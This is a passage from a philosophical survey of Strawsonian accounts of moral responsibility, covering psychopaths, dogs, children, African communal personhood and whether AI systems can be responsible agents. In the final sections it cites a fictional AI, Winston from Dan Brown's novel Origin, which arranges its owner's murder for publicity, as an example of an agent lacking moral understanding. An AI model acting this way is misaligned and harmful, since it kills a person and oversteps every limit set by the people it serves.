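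None of the conditions mentions resentment or gratitude. This is surprising if Strawson thought that reactive attitudes make people responsible. De Mesel explains it by distinguishing how a concept works from why we have it. The conditions describe how the concept of responsibility works. The attitudes help to explain why we have it. We care whether other people show us goodwill, ill will or indifference, and we need to express this concern. The concept of poison is similar. We would probably not have it if nothing could make us ill, but arsenic is poisonous because of its effect on the body, not because we want to avoid it.

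Our concern with quality of will also explains why these conditions are on the list. Compulsion, for example, matters because it affects what an action shows about someone's will. De Mesel thinks this makes it harder to argue that determinism would undermine responsibility, since one would have to establish that determinism would prevent people from ever showing good or ill will. But a critic could accept that people would still show ill will if determinism were true, and deny that showing it is enough to deserve blame.

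De Mesel concludes that, in Strawson's view, responsibility depends on our responses in one sense but not in another. We can state the conditions for responsibility without mentioning the reactive attitudes, but we cannot fully understand the concept without them. He sees this as a shift of emphasis from "Freedom and Resentment", not a major change of mind. If he is right, the objection about Falaise largely fails against Strawson, because no amount of anger could have given the sow moral attitudes to act on.

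However, the list does not settle some difficult cases. Suppose Carl befriends his elderly neighbour Ruth, persuades her to lend him her savings and spends them on a car. Nobody forced him, he knew what he was doing, and he could have left her alone. But Carl is a psychopath and has never cared whether something would hurt another person. Strawson requires an agent to have the mental resources to do otherwise, but he does not say whether a conscience is one of them.

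### What psychopaths understand

Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. Psychopaths can usually say which acts other people consider wrong, but they may not understand why. In a small study published in 1995, the psychologist James Blair asked patients in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopaths mostly failed to distinguish between the two. They tended to treat both as wrong even if the rules allowed them, perhaps to make a good impression.

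Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in a 2012 study of American prisoners. They told the prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, so condemning everything would not help. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. Many real psychopaths may therefore understand more than the psychopaths in philosophers' examples, who often cannot grasp moral reasons at all. But sorting acts correctly is a fairly weak test, since Carl could do it without seeing why Ruth's trust should matter.

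### Understanding and accepting demands

Gary Watson complained in 1987 that Strawson tells us whom we exempt but not why. He proposed that reactive attitudes are forms of communication. When we resent someone, we address a moral demand to them, which makes sense only if they can understand it. Watson therefore exempts small children and people whose mental illness prevents them from understanding such demands. Anna need not say anything to Ben, but he must be someone who could understand her if she did.

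Watson tested this idea on Robert Harris, who had a brutal childhood. In 1978, Harris murdered two teenage boys in California to use their car in a bank robbery, then ate what was left of their lunch. Russell (2011), in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, notes that there was no evidence that Harris was insane. Apart from the question of his childhood, Harris's attitude to other people raises a problem for Watson. He seemed to have rejected the moral community altogether, so he was very unlikely to respond to a demand for decency. If that exempted him from blame, people could escape it by becoming bad enough.

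Watson saw this danger, and concluded that if moral address required a real prospect of dialogue, extreme evil would count as an exemption. A defender of his view can distinguish people who reject a demand from people who cannot understand it. Harris may have understood what his victims wanted and despised them for it. Watson later argued that psychopaths are different, because they cannot recognise other people's claims on them. He thinks this stops them from being accountable, although their actions can still be cruel and reflect badly on them.

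Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that a responsible agent needs more than understanding. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could point out that it hurts, and he might move because pain is bad and anyone who can stop it has a reason to. Or you could demand that he move because he has no right to stand there, which gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make that demand. Darwall thinks that when we hold someone responsible, we assume they can recognise this authority and make the same demand of themselves. He calls this ability second-personal competence.

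A young child lacks this competence if she moves only because her father sounds cross. So does a psychopath who understands that you want him to move but would move only to avoid a fight. Darwall's requirement explains why guilt matters, because people who feel guilty hold themselves to a demand that others could make of them. It also explains why the benefits of blaming someone do not show that he deserves it. Blaming Carl might deter other swindlers even if he could not recognise Ruth's authority to demand honesty.

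Other philosophers, including Matthew Talbert, think of blame as a protest. If Carl treats Ruth's savings as his to take, his conduct implies that her interests do not count, and she can protest against this even if he could never agree with her. On Talbert's view, a psychopath can be blameworthy as long as he can judge what he has reason to do, even if he cannot recognise moral reasons. This fits what victims often feel. But we do not protest against a wolf that kills sheep, so Talbert has to show that Carl's judgement that Ruth does not matter differs from a wolf's indifference. His best answer is that Carl can consider Ruth's interests and dismiss them, while the wolf never considers the sheep's interests.

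### Fairness and self-control

Wallace bases exemptions on fairness. He connects resentment, indignation and guilt with moral obligations, and argues that it is fair to hold someone to an obligation only if they have what he calls reflective self-control. This is the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to control one's behaviour accordingly. A four-year-old has too little of both. A man with a severe compulsion may grasp the reasons but be unable to act on them. Wallace thinks psychopathy can exempt people too, since someone who cannot see why a moral reason matters cannot use it to guide his actions.

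Wallace has general powers in mind, so Carl could have the power to respond to moral reasons even if he was not using it when he took Ruth's money. This helps Wallace argue that determinism would not make blame unfair, because people could have such powers even if earlier events determined how they used them. Russell objects that having a power does not give someone control over how he exercises it on a particular occasion. If Carl could not have used his self-control any better that afternoon, it is not obvious why it is fair to blame him for using it badly. According to Russell, Wallace in effect refuses to require this further control because requiring it would concede the argument to his opponents.

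### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker suspects there is no single answer about people like Carl. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), he distinguishes three kinds of responsibility by the feelings that go with them. Attributability goes with disdain and admiration, which respond to a person's character, and someone has it if his actions express a character of his own. Answerability goes with regret and pride, which respond to the quality of a person's judgement, and it requires an ability to weigh reasons for and against acting. Accountability goes with anger and gratitude, which respond to how much regard a person shows for others.

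An infant has none of these kinds of responsibility, but other people may have some and lack the rest. Carl's treatment of Ruth is typical of him, so disdain for him seems fitting. He is also answerable to the extent that he can weigh reasons, although he may be bad at it. Shoemaker thinks accountability requires a capacity for regard that involves empathy. If Carl cannot imagine what it means to Ruth to lose her savings, or feel anything about it, he is not accountable to her and her anger is misplaced, though her disdain may still fit.

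This plausibly explains why psychopaths leave many people undecided. But it would be strange to tell Ruth to despise Carl without being angry with him, because his coldness is a large part of what makes her angry. Shoemaker could answer that her anger is natural but assumes Carl could have cared about her.

### Capacities that are ordinary in a community

According to Pamela Hieronymi, how much self-control or empathy someone needs to be a fit target of resentment depends on what other people are like. In *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism* (2024), she interprets Strawson as exempting people who are not capable of ordinary relationships, where "ordinary" means roughly statistically typical. She imagines a society whose members all naturally have the memory, attention and self-control that we have when fairly drunk. Since demands adjust to what people can ordinarily manage, an outburst that we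 would find insulting would be unremarkable there.

On this view, a responsible person must be able to cope tolerably well with the expectations around them, and the people we exempt are always a minority. Hieronymi allows that smaller groups can have their own standards, as in primary school classrooms and homes for people with impaired memories. For example, asking the same question ten times may be acceptable in such a home even if it would be rude elsewhere.

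It is harder to say how Hieronymi would treat Carl. *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility* (Beglin, 2024) reports that she has written elsewhere that responsible people must be able to recognise others as rightly making claims on them, which suggests that many psychopaths are exempt. But she has also argued that resentment responds to a threat to one's standing in the community. On her view, an adult psychopath can pose this threat in a way that a child cannot, because society has marked children as dependent. Beglin is unsure how these ideas fit together.

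The view also has the disturbing consequence that if most people gradually became as callous as Carl, their expectations would fall, and some of what we now call disrespect would no longer count as such. Strawson's account does limit how far expectations could fall, because he thought no society could exist unless its members mostly followed some rules, which Hieronymi takes to include minimal rules against theft and deceit. But a society can follow such rules and still treat many of its members with contempt.

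Hieronymi replies that people also have ideals, such as equality, by which they can criticise a whole society's standards. She thinks they need not prove an ideal correct before using it. Conduct can then be respectful by a society's usual standards but disrespectful by the standards equality would require. She admits that a reformer who resents everyone for falling short will probably be isolated, because others will dismiss her as ungenerous or, if she falls short herself, as a hypocrite. Hieronymi's reply shows how somebody could condemn a callous society from within, but it does not settle whether the reformer would be right to resent a particular neighbour who had never been able to do better.

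### The concern behind the attitudes

Most of these accounts begin with what a reactive attitude does, such as making a demand or responding to disregard, and work out what its target must be capable of. Beglin, in *Two Strawsonian Strategies for Accounting for Morally Responsible Agency*, argues that this is the wrong place to start, because the attitudes are too varied. Resentment may address a demand to someone, but forgiveness does not obviously do so. A polite rejection can hurt a man's feelings even though it shows no disregard for him. Theorists who consider only resentment, indignation and guilt avoid the problem, but they leave out much of what treating someone as responsible involves. If they include all the attitudes, they may end up with a list of unrelated abilities.

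Beglin therefore looks for the concern that makes us prone to all these attitudes. His analogy is being nervous when children play near a vase. Someone could criticize your fear by telling you that the vase is in no danger, or criticize the concern behind the fear by telling you that the vase is hideous and not worth worrying about. Beglin thinks that resenting a man for shouting slurs during a psychotic episode is a mistake of the second kind. The man may really have used the words, but it is inappropriate to be invested in what he does in the way that makes us prone to resentment.

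In his 2024 paper, Beglin describes this investment as treating someone as a "normative interlocutor", a person with whom we work out what should matter between us. His example is an engaged couple, Fabiana and Matt. Matt wants Fabiana to take his surname so that his traditional parents will accept her, and she wants to keep her own. If Matt gives in because he has a headache and is tired of the argument, she gets what she asked for but may still be dissatisfied, because she wants him to see that her independence matters. Beglin thinks we want something similar, in a weaker form, from a stranger who drops litter in front of us.

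He rejects the suggestion that other people's attitudes matter to us only because of their social effects. Suppose a racist politician gives a speech that backfires and increases public support for immigrants. The speech makes immigrants' standing more secure, but people can still properly resent the politician for it. A disease that killed everyone who respected you would damage your standing, but you could not properly resent the disease.

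Beglin says a normative interlocutor must at least be able to reason and value things. It may also need the ability to reason with us and a fairly stable outlook that it can examine critically. Infants clearly do not qualify. He leaves open whether psychopaths do, partly because Watson has suggested both that they lack this self-scrutiny and that they might still be able to answer for themselves in social life. Carl could argue with Ruth about the money for hours, but it is much harder to know whether he would be working out with her what should matter or only saying whatever might calm her down.

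Beglin's approach makes better sense of hurt feelings and forgiveness than accounts that rely on resentment alone. But it still faces the question of what explains responsibility. If it is inappropriate to treat a baby as an interlocutor, this is presumably because she has no outlook on what matters. Her inability to have one then seems to explain why she is not responsible.

### What is left of the relationship

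All these accounts require abilities that people can keep when they are alone, so Strawson's followers may have just rebuilt the capacity view and added some remarks about emotion. Russell discusses an objection of this kind from Angela Smith, who distinguishes being at fault from being someone whom a particular person may properly blame. A stranger may know that a man is inconsiderate to his wife but think it is not a stranger's place to resent him. The husband is still at fault, so Smith concludes that facts about proper blame do not determine who is responsible.

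This suspicion applies most strongly to Wallace, because reflective self-control can be described without mentioning resentment. He thinks that a judgement of responsibility would be superficial without its connection to such feelings, but this concerns what the judgement means to the person making it. He allows that Mr Spock, the emotionless character in *Star Trek*, could be responsible without being able to hold anyone responsible. Russell doubts that a planet of Spocks would have responsible agents in any full sense. He argues that emotions make moral considerations stand out and give them weight, so a responsible agent must also be able to hold herself and others responsible.

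Watson, Darwall and Beglin tie moral agency more closely to relationships, because the abilities they describe are abilities to deal with other people. Speaking French is a similar ability. A woman alone on an island can still speak French, but nobody could explain what that ability is without mentioning conversation. Similarly, she could still be able to accept a demand, even with nobody there to make one. We would have to mention relationships to explain the kind of ability moral agency requires, but she could have that ability without being in a relationship. Shoemaker's accountability is relational in this sense, but attributability is much less so, since a person can have a cruel or generous character whether or not he understands anyone's demands.

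Hieronymi gives relationships the largest role, because on her reading the amount of ability a person needs depends on the people around them. A man born with the self-control of someone fairly drunk might be exempt for many of his outbursts in our society, but in her imaginary society he would be as responsible as anyone. If he moved from one to the other, his status would change even though his brain had not. This change would not be arbitrary in the way that the trial of a sow in Falaise was, because his new neighbours would ask only for what he could give, whereas the court blamed the sow for failing to meet a demand it could never have understood.

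## The view that taking part in moral practices makes a moral agent

Even on Hieronymi's account, a responsible person needs certain abilities. On the practice-first view, a person is a moral agent because she takes part in exchanges of blame, thanks, excuses and forgiveness, and her abilities matter because they let her take part.

In *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, Behdadi defends this view and uses it to argue that dogs can be moral agents. Behdadi draws on several philosophers who build on Strawson to describe moral exchanges. Michael McKenna compares them to a conversation, in which someone's action shows how they regard you, you respond with resentment, and they reply with an apology or excuse. Maureen Sie compares them to traffic. Drivers follow most rules without thinking and start paying attention when something unexpected happens, such as a collision. Blame and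 excuses work like road markings, showing people which actions others will accept.

According to Behdadi, a being must be able to recognise norms and come to care about following them to take part in moral practices. It must also react when others break them, and respond intelligibly when others react to its own behaviour. None of this obviously requires speech or careful reflection, so some animals might qualify.

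### Dogs at play

When dogs play-fight, they growl, chase and bite much as they would in a real fight. A dog that wants to play makes a play bow, crouching on its front legs with its rear in the air. If the other dog is facing away, the first dog usually barks or paws to get its attention before bowing. During the game, strong dogs bite less hard than they could. They also sometimes roll onto their backs, which would be dangerous if their partners did not observe some limits.

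Dogs also react when a partner goes too far. Behdadi quotes a description of two dogs, Jethro and Zeke, in which Zeke would stop playing for a moment if Jethro bit too hard, and Jethro would bow. Behdadi thinks Zeke is demanding an explanation by stopping, and Jethro gives one by bowing to show that he was only playing. Dogs avoid or chase off others that keep biting too hard, or that bow and then attack. They are more lenient with puppies, much as people are with small children. After a fight, a dog may approach its opponent peacefully, and a third dog may go over to the victim.

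Behdadi argues that these similarities are more than superficial. Humans, wolves and dogs all live in groups whose members cooperate and compete, so they need ways to control conflict. Behdadi claims that they meet this need through similar dispositions, including a disposition to follow norms for their own sake. Fear of punishment would not explain why play seldom turns into fighting even when one dog is much bigger than the other and so has little to fear.

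But even the biggest dog has something to lose, because a playmate that gets hurt may stop playing. The evidence that dogs apologise is also weaker than the story of Jethro suggests. In 2016, Sarah-Elizabeth Byosiere, Julia Espinosa and Barbara Smuts reported that adult pet dogs mostly bowed after a brief pause in play. They concluded that bows restart the game rather than smooth over rough or ambiguous moves. This could also explain Jethro's bow, since Zeke had stopped playing. The guilty look that many owners recognise is also weak evidence of remorse. In a 2009 experiment by Alexandra Horowitz, dogs looked guilty mainly when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had eaten a forbidden treat.

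Behdadi expects critics to object that dogs cannot give reasons, and replies that people often give reasons without words. If somebody shoves you in a cafeteria queue, you may say "ouch" and glare at him. He looks surprised and raises his hands, and you understand that it was an accident. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks moral exchanges need language. However, the man in the queue could also replace any soup he spilled, and he would probably be more careful in other crowded places. His gesture counts as an apology partly because he would also do these other things, and we know much less about what else Jethro would do after he bows.

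It is also unclear whether the rules of play are moral rules for the dogs. Footballers react to a handball and accept a free kick for it, but nobody thinks a handball is morally wrong in itself. The dogs' rule against hurting each other looks more like a moral rule than their rule about bowing first, but the dogs may not make this distinction.

Critics might add that a moral agent must not only follow norms but also act for the right kind of reasons. Behdadi points out that people often make moral judgements automatically and misidentify their reasons when asked. This is evidence against requiring conscious deliberation before every moral act, though a being that could never deliberate might not be answerable for what it did.

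### Making complaints and answering them

In a later paper, *Blame as participant anger*, Behdadi (2024) distinguishes two positions in a moral exchange. The claimant blames someone, and the defendant has to answer. Most adults can occupy both positions. Behdadi argues that toddlers and dogs can be claimants even though they are rarely, if ever, fit to be defendants.

One of Behdadi's examples is a three-year-old, Nour. Her father promises that she can lick the frosting off the beaters, but then he rinses them out of habit, and she cries angrily at him. She may be blaming him for breaking his promise, or she may just be frustrated that the frosting is gone. Behdadi suggests distinguishing the two by what would end her anger. Frustration ends when someone gets past the obstacle, while someone who blames wants acknowledgement from the person who did wrong. If Nour is blaming her father, laughing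 at her will not satisfy her, but saying he is sorry that he forgot might.

Nour's father could test this by silently giving her another spoonful of frosting, or by apologising and giving her nothing. If the frosting calmed her but the apology didn't, she was probably just frustrated. Studies have found that young children appreciate apologies and take people's intentions into account, so her anger is plausibly at least partly blame.

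Behdadi's example of a dog is less convincing. Molly, the dog, ducks away when a visitor tries to pat her head. He persists, so she growls and finally snaps at the air. Behdadi argues that she is communicating with him, because she would avoid or kill a mosquito without warning it. But if Molly calms down when the visitor backs away, we cannot tell whether she wanted him to acknowledge her complaint or to remove his hand, since he does both.

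McKenna thinks that holding others responsible and being responsible depend on the same skills, just as competent speakers of a language can also understand it. Behdadi accepts that the same basic features underlie both, but denies that people must therefore be able to make equal demands on each other. For example, a toddler finds it much harder than an adult to leave a tray of cookies alone for half an hour, so it would be unfair to blame her as we would blame an adult for taking one. But she might still have a fair complaint if the adult ate the cookie he had promised her.

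This is a good reason to take children's anger more seriously. But a being that can only make complaints, and can never properly be the target of one, is not answerable for anything. Behdadi calls such beings moral agents in a broader sense, which does not imply that they can do wrong.

### How blame can help to create responsibility

Children eventually become answerable, partly because of other people's complaints. McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, argues that the ability to respond to moral reasons is a skill, like speaking a language. Unlike the fragility of a glass, such a skill is gradually lost without practice. Moral skill also needs feedback from others, since people work out together how they should treat one another, and what they expect keeps changing.

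According to McGeer, blame supplies some of this feedback. If you blame me for interrupting you, you are asking me to recognise a reason I ignored and to do better. If I apologise and you forgive me, I may become more confident and better at noticing such reasons. If I instead think your complaint is unfair and become indignant, one or both of us may learn from the argument. McGeer calls reactive attitudes "proleptic", meaning they help to bring about the ability they presuppose.

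The clearest example is bringing up children, where rehearsing moral practices turns into taking part in them. When a father tells his four-year-old daughter that she should have let her brother have a turn, he treats her as slightly more considerate than she is, which helps her become more considerate. McGeer's idea also explains why a parent can be right to reproach a child who is not fully to blame.

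The process works only if the child can begin to understand the reproach. Parents who scold a newborn for crying teach him nothing. A puppy may learn to stay off the sofa because its owner sounds cross, but if it only learns to avoid that tone of voice, the scolding is just conditioning. McGeer therefore requires that an agent can be influenced by reactive attitudes and experiences them as moral address. Carl, the psychopath who spent Ruth's savings, might change his behaviour to avoid trouble without experiencing her anger in this way. Blame can also fail with people who could have learned from it, such as a boy who stops listening to his teachers because they blame him for everything.

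McGeer holds that this susceptibility is all an agent needs to be responsible. The four-year-old seems to have it already, although few people would hold her as responsible as they would an adult. McGeer could answer that skills come in degrees, so the child is responsible to a small degree.

McGeer does not hold the practice-first view as defined here. In her account, other people's demands develop and maintain a person's moral agency, but the person is responsible because they can respond to moral reasons. A castaway whom nobody has blamed for decades would therefore be answerable for a theft, as long as he could still recognise that stealing is wrong.

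### Personhood through community

Several African philosophers have given communities a larger role. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that, in traditional African thought, people become persons in the full sense gradually, as the community takes them in and they carry out the obligations of their place in it. They can also fail to become persons in this sense. He noted that English speakers sometimes call a baby "it" but would hardly call an adult that.

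This resembles the practice-first view, but personhood in Menkiti's sense is not the same as moral agency. Suppose a young man fails to become a full person because he neglects his duties to his parents. To have those duties, he must already be a moral agent. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye also objected that a community helps its members develop their moral capacities but does not create those capacities.

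Thaddeus Metz bases his theory of moral status on African ideas about communal relationships, in which people identify with each other and care about each other's good. He argues that a being's moral status depends on its capacity to be part of such relationships, either by caring for others or by being cared for. His theory is mainly about moral patients. It is also partly a capacity view, since a being can have this capacity without belonging to any community.

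Some philosophers have applied these ideas to artificial intelligence. Christopher Wareham argued in 2021 that an African account of personhood that seems to admit only human beings could also admit AI systems. Mark Coeckelbergh has considered what it would mean to create a robot that belonged in a culture shaped by ubuntu, a southern African idea often summed up as "a person is a person through other people." On Menkiti's account, a community could not make a robot a person just by naming it and inviting it to ceremonies, because the robot would also need obligations it could carry out or neglect.

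### Moral standing and relationships

Coeckelbergh's work on robots belongs to a more general theory. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) criticise the usual way of deciding what deserves moral consideration. Philosophers typically choose a property they think is sufficient for moral standing, such as sentience, and then check whether an animal or machine has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think this reverses what happens. People first encounter the animal or machine in some relationship and respond to it as something that matters or doesn't. They then identify properties that seem to justify the response.

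A family with a pet pig, for instance, will readily notice how clever she is, while a company that raises thousands of pigs for meat is more likely to treat them as raw material. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want us to examine the practices that lead people to see animals in this way, including the language and technology involved. Coeckelbergh also argues that by declaring that something has moral status, people help to give it that status.

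Critics, including Henrik Skaug Sætra and Sven Nyholm, reply that properties still matter, partly because they affect how we relate to things. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they do not reject properties, but that we know them only as they appear to us in our relationships. That may be how the family finds out that a pig is in pain, but it does not follow that the pain depends on anyone's relationship with the pig. The pigs on the farm may be suffering just as much.

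Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are mainly concerned with moral patients, and their approach is harder to extend to moral agents. If a town decides to care for a river, it can stop polluting it and protect its banks, and the river need not do anything. But the town cannot make the river answerable for a flood just by changing its own behaviour, because the river itself would have to answer.

### Whether to include machines

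In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) suggest that philosophers stop asking whether machines are moral agents. Some writers require consciousness and free will for moral agency, while others, such as Floridi and Sanders, require only certain kinds of behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe argue that these writers often mean different things by "moral agent", and that their disagreement does little to help people decide how to deal with machines.

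They propose asking instead how far people *should* include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The answer might depend on how valuable a machine's work is, how much harm it could do and whether including it would change how people treat one another. People might include very advanced machines gradually, much as adults hold children more responsible as they grow up.

Behdadi and Munthe also think it would be better to treat some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude real moral agents. A similar policy is often sensible for moral patients, because unnecessary kindness usually does little harm. Blaming a machine that is not a moral agent is riskier, because it may let the people behind the machine escape blame, as Véliz fears.

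People may need to decide how to treat machines long before philosophers agree about what machines are, so the practical question is worth asking. But a good reason to treat something as responsible does not necessarily make it responsible. Suppose a teacher lets her class put a puppet on trial for stealing chalk, to teach the children to listen to both sides. The trial might be an excellent lesson, but the puppet would not be responsible for any theft, because it cannot steal. Behdadi and Munthe recognise that if the benefits to society were reason enough to hold machines responsible, they might also be reason enough to hold infants responsible.

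They also describe a demarcation problem. Any test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included, while a test lenient enough to include them all may also admit machines.

### People whom capacity tests exclude

Some philosophers think that tests of capacity already exclude people unjustly. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), the script of a conference talk, brings together several of their criticisms. It mainly criticises the assumption that moral responsibility requires capacities typical of neurotypical adults, meaning adults without conditions such as autism. The philosopher August Gorman finds the pity in Strawson's discussion of mental illness dehumanising. The talk adds that other people force many disabled people out of the moral community, for example by refusing to employ them or putting them in hospital against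 their will, so their exclusion is not simply due to inability. Another criticism is that philosophers speculate about these people's agency when they could ask them about it.

This is a strong objection to using a diagnosis as a test of moral agency. A man with schizophrenia may have delusions about his neighbours and still understand why he should repay a loan. Asking him how he made a decision will often reveal more than his diagnosis does. But a capacity theorist can accept all this and say that the man has the relevant capacities, and that people who exempted him failed to notice them.

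Basing moral agency on participation would not necessarily be fairer. Suppose an autistic woman apologises to a colleague in a flat voice and without looking at him. He and others in the office conclude that she does not mean it and stop telling her when she has upset them, which gives her fewer chances to take part in moral practices. If moral agency depended on taking part in the way others expect, their narrow idea of an apology would make her less of a moral agent, but it is more plausible that they have misjudged her.

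Exemptions can also protect people. A man who attacked a nurse because of a delusion may well agree, once he has recovered, that it would be cruel to blame him as though he had acted out of spite. Taking him seriously involves listening to his account of the attack, but does not require holding him fully answerable for it.

### Prejudice, fashion and mistaken inclusion

The talk *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* reports Jules Holroyd's argument that theories based on a community's practices have trouble explaining how those practices could be unjust. The talk illustrates the problem by comparing being responsible with being fashionable, and presents this as McGeer's own view, but McGeer uses the comparison to explain a view she rejects. One person can be wrong about what is fashionable, but the people who set the fashion cannot all be wrong about it. If responsibility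 worked this way, the court at Falaise could not have been wrong about the sow. Someone who accepted this could reply that trying animals seems absurd to us only because we have absorbed our own society's customs. McGeer thinks that people who believe some beings really do not deserve blame will find this hard to accept.

Disagreements between societies create a similar problem. Some Indigenous philosophers hold that rivers and salmon have responsibilities, and they seem to disagree with people who deny this. But if each community's practices determined who was responsible, the two groups would not really disagree, just as English and French speakers don't disagree about the word for "dog".

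Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to the charge that their approach allows anything by arguing that moral status is a social fact. On their view, individuals cannot decide it for themselves, and a community has to establish and renew its standards cooperatively. This limits what one person can do on a whim, but it does not prevent a whole community from being prejudiced, since slavery was also a social fact.

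The practice-first view has a better answer if taking part depends on what a being does, not on whether others recognise it. Enslaved people in the United States blamed and forgave others and kept promises, whatever their owners thought of them. Courts in slave states generally did not let them testify against white people, but did punish them for crimes. In 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that Virginia's long list of capital crimes for Black people was an admission that slaves were responsible beings. On this version of the view, slaveholders who denied that enslaved people were responsible beings were wrong about who was taking part.

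The view can also explain why some beings are not moral agents. Nothing the sow did could count as answering the charge against her. Behdadi requires participants to have come to care about norms, which Block's lookup table would not have done, even though it would print suitable apologies.

However, these answers depend on abilities, such as understanding an accusation. Suppose a woman who has avoided everyone for years burns down a neighbour's barn out of spite. She has not been taking part in any moral practice, but she is answerable as soon as she lights the match, before anyone knows about the fire. A defender could say that she takes part once her neighbour blames her, but that doesn't explain why she was answerable before then.

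She was able to take part all along, and this ability may be enough to make her a moral agent. Behdadi (2024), in *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, defines moral agency as the competence to participate in practices of moral responsibility. On this definition, the woman can be a moral agent while she is alone, and whole communities can be wrong about whom they include. But someone can have this competence without using it, so taking part is no longer what makes her a moral agent.

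## What Strawson's approach says about artificial agents

If moral agency is the competence to take part in practices of responsibility, a machine could have that competence before anyone let it take part. Strawson wrote about human beings, so his followers have had to work out what the competence would be in anything nonhuman. Many start with corporations, because people already praise and blame corporations.

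### From corporations to machines

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2003 that corporations and other groups can be fit targets of reactive attitudes. Smith and Vickers (2021) write in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* that she begins with how people react to groups. Many people are angry with tobacco companies, and not only with the executives who spoke for them, for lying for years about the harm that cigarettes do. People also admire Doctors Without Borders as an organisation. They can also tell a group from its members. A voter might blame a group in Congress for how it voted, or one representative for her own vote, or both.

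People could be wrong to resent companies, so Tollefsen asks whether a group's conduct can show ill will and whether the group is capable of moral address. She thinks groups are capable of moral address because they can deliberate. A committee can gather more information than any of its members, and the committee makes the decision. If a regulator accuses a company of lying, its board can discuss the charge, admit it and change the advertising. Margaret Gilbert adds that groups have reactive attitudes of their own. An employee may feel remorse as a member of her company for something she did not do and would never have done by herself.

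Christian List has extended this kind of argument to artificial intelligence. Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that List thinks a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them, get the information it needs, and control which option it takes. A company can make such judgements through a compliance department or an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not have something that serves the same function.

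But the members of an ethics committee are people who can understand a complaint and feel ashamed. A program that checks another program's output might play the committee's role in the organisation without having its members' understanding. Corporations are good evidence that a moral agent need not be a single living thing, but not that something can be a moral agent when nobody in it understands what others demand.

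### Two conditions for a responsible machine

Smith and Vickers apply Strawson's account to AI because a responsible machine would join an existing moral community. Its human members would need to understand why the machine was responsible, which would be hard if the standard for machines were unrelated to the one for people. Smith and Vickers also object to designing a standard for machines that leaves out reactive attitudes. Anyone who does so has already assumed that machines can be responsible and will never have such attitudes.

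They follow Hieronymi's reading of Strawson, on which people need the capacities that are ordinary in their community. The core capacities, according to Smith and Vickers, are the ability to have reactive attitudes, to recognise other people's reactive attitudes as demands, and to respond to those demands. They hold that an AI system is morally responsible only if it meets two conditions:

- The moral community is disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes.
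- It really has the core capacities, in the way that other members of the community generally do.

The second condition exists because people can resent the wrong things. Someone who bangs his knee on a coffee table and sincerely resents it has made a mistake, and his resentment does not make the table responsible. Smith and Vickers agree with Coeckelbergh that people will learn what machines are like by living with them. Unlike him, they think the machines' actual properties determine whether blame is appropriate.

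The first condition is harder to defend. Suppose a machine had all the core capacities, but the people of one town thought so little of machines that they never resented it. Under the first condition, the machine would not be responsible for cheating a customer there, though it would be responsible for the same fraud in the next town. Its responsibility would depend on its neighbours' prejudices. Smith and Vickers could say that the townspeople would resent the machine if they knew what it was like, but then its responsibility would depend almost entirely on the second condition.

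### Whether blame requires emotion

Smith and Vickers argue that a responsible machine must have emotions. Full members of the moral community must be capable of reactive attitudes, such as resentment and guilt. These attitudes consist partly of emotions, so something without emotions could not have them.

One of Smith and Vickers's examples is Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. Winston arranges its owner's public murder to draw more attention to an announcement he is about to make. It plans very well, but it lacks empathy and cannot grasp what is morally wrong with the plan. Smith and Vickers therefore don't count it as a candidate for responsibility.

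The argument assumes that whoever can properly be blamed must also be able to blame. Wallace denied this when he accepted that the emotionless Mr Spock could be responsible. The best reply is that guilt makes people go over what they did, want to put it right and dread doing it again. A person who could do none of this would be a poor target for blame, however well she understood the accusation.

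*Find the Gap*, a paper on AI and responsible agency, makes a similar point about vulnerability. Like McGeer, it treats responsibility as a skill that people maintain through dialogue. The victim's indignation and the wrongdoer's shame keep this dialogue going. Machines have no moral emotions and are not receptive to anyone else's, so the dialogue cannot start. For example, dread of facing a patient's family gives a surgeon a motive to check the dose twice, and a machine lacks that motive.

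Language models are receptive to complaints in the sense that if a user angrily calls an answer careless, the next answer may be more careful. But a polite instruction to take more care might have the same effect. To be receptive in the relevant sense, the model would need to treat the anger as showing that it had let someone down. Whether it could do so without feeling anything is part of the wider dispute about consciousness.

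The emotion requirement is also a problem for anyone who argues that machines can be moral agents because corporations can. A tobacco company has no feelings apart from those of its members, but it may meet the requirement if their remorse can count as its own. A language model has no members. Its developers might feel remorse about what it did, but this would be a reason to count the developers or their company as responsible, not the model.

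### Imitations of moral agents

Smith and Vickers call an AI system strong if it behaves indistinguishably from normal agents and has an inner life, and weak if it successfully imitates human behaviour but has no will. They conclude that a weak AI is never morally responsible, but that a strong AI with the right emotional capacities would be. Such an AI would differ from us only in being artificial, which they think makes no moral difference.

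Smith and Vickers compare weak AI to a coffee table. It cannot show ill will because it has no will, however convincingly it responds to an angry user. Its conduct may still show somebody else's ill will. If a programmer builds a system to cheat pensioners, the pensioners can resent the programmer. When nobody could have predicted what the system would do and nobody was negligent, Smith and Vickers think that no one is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias.

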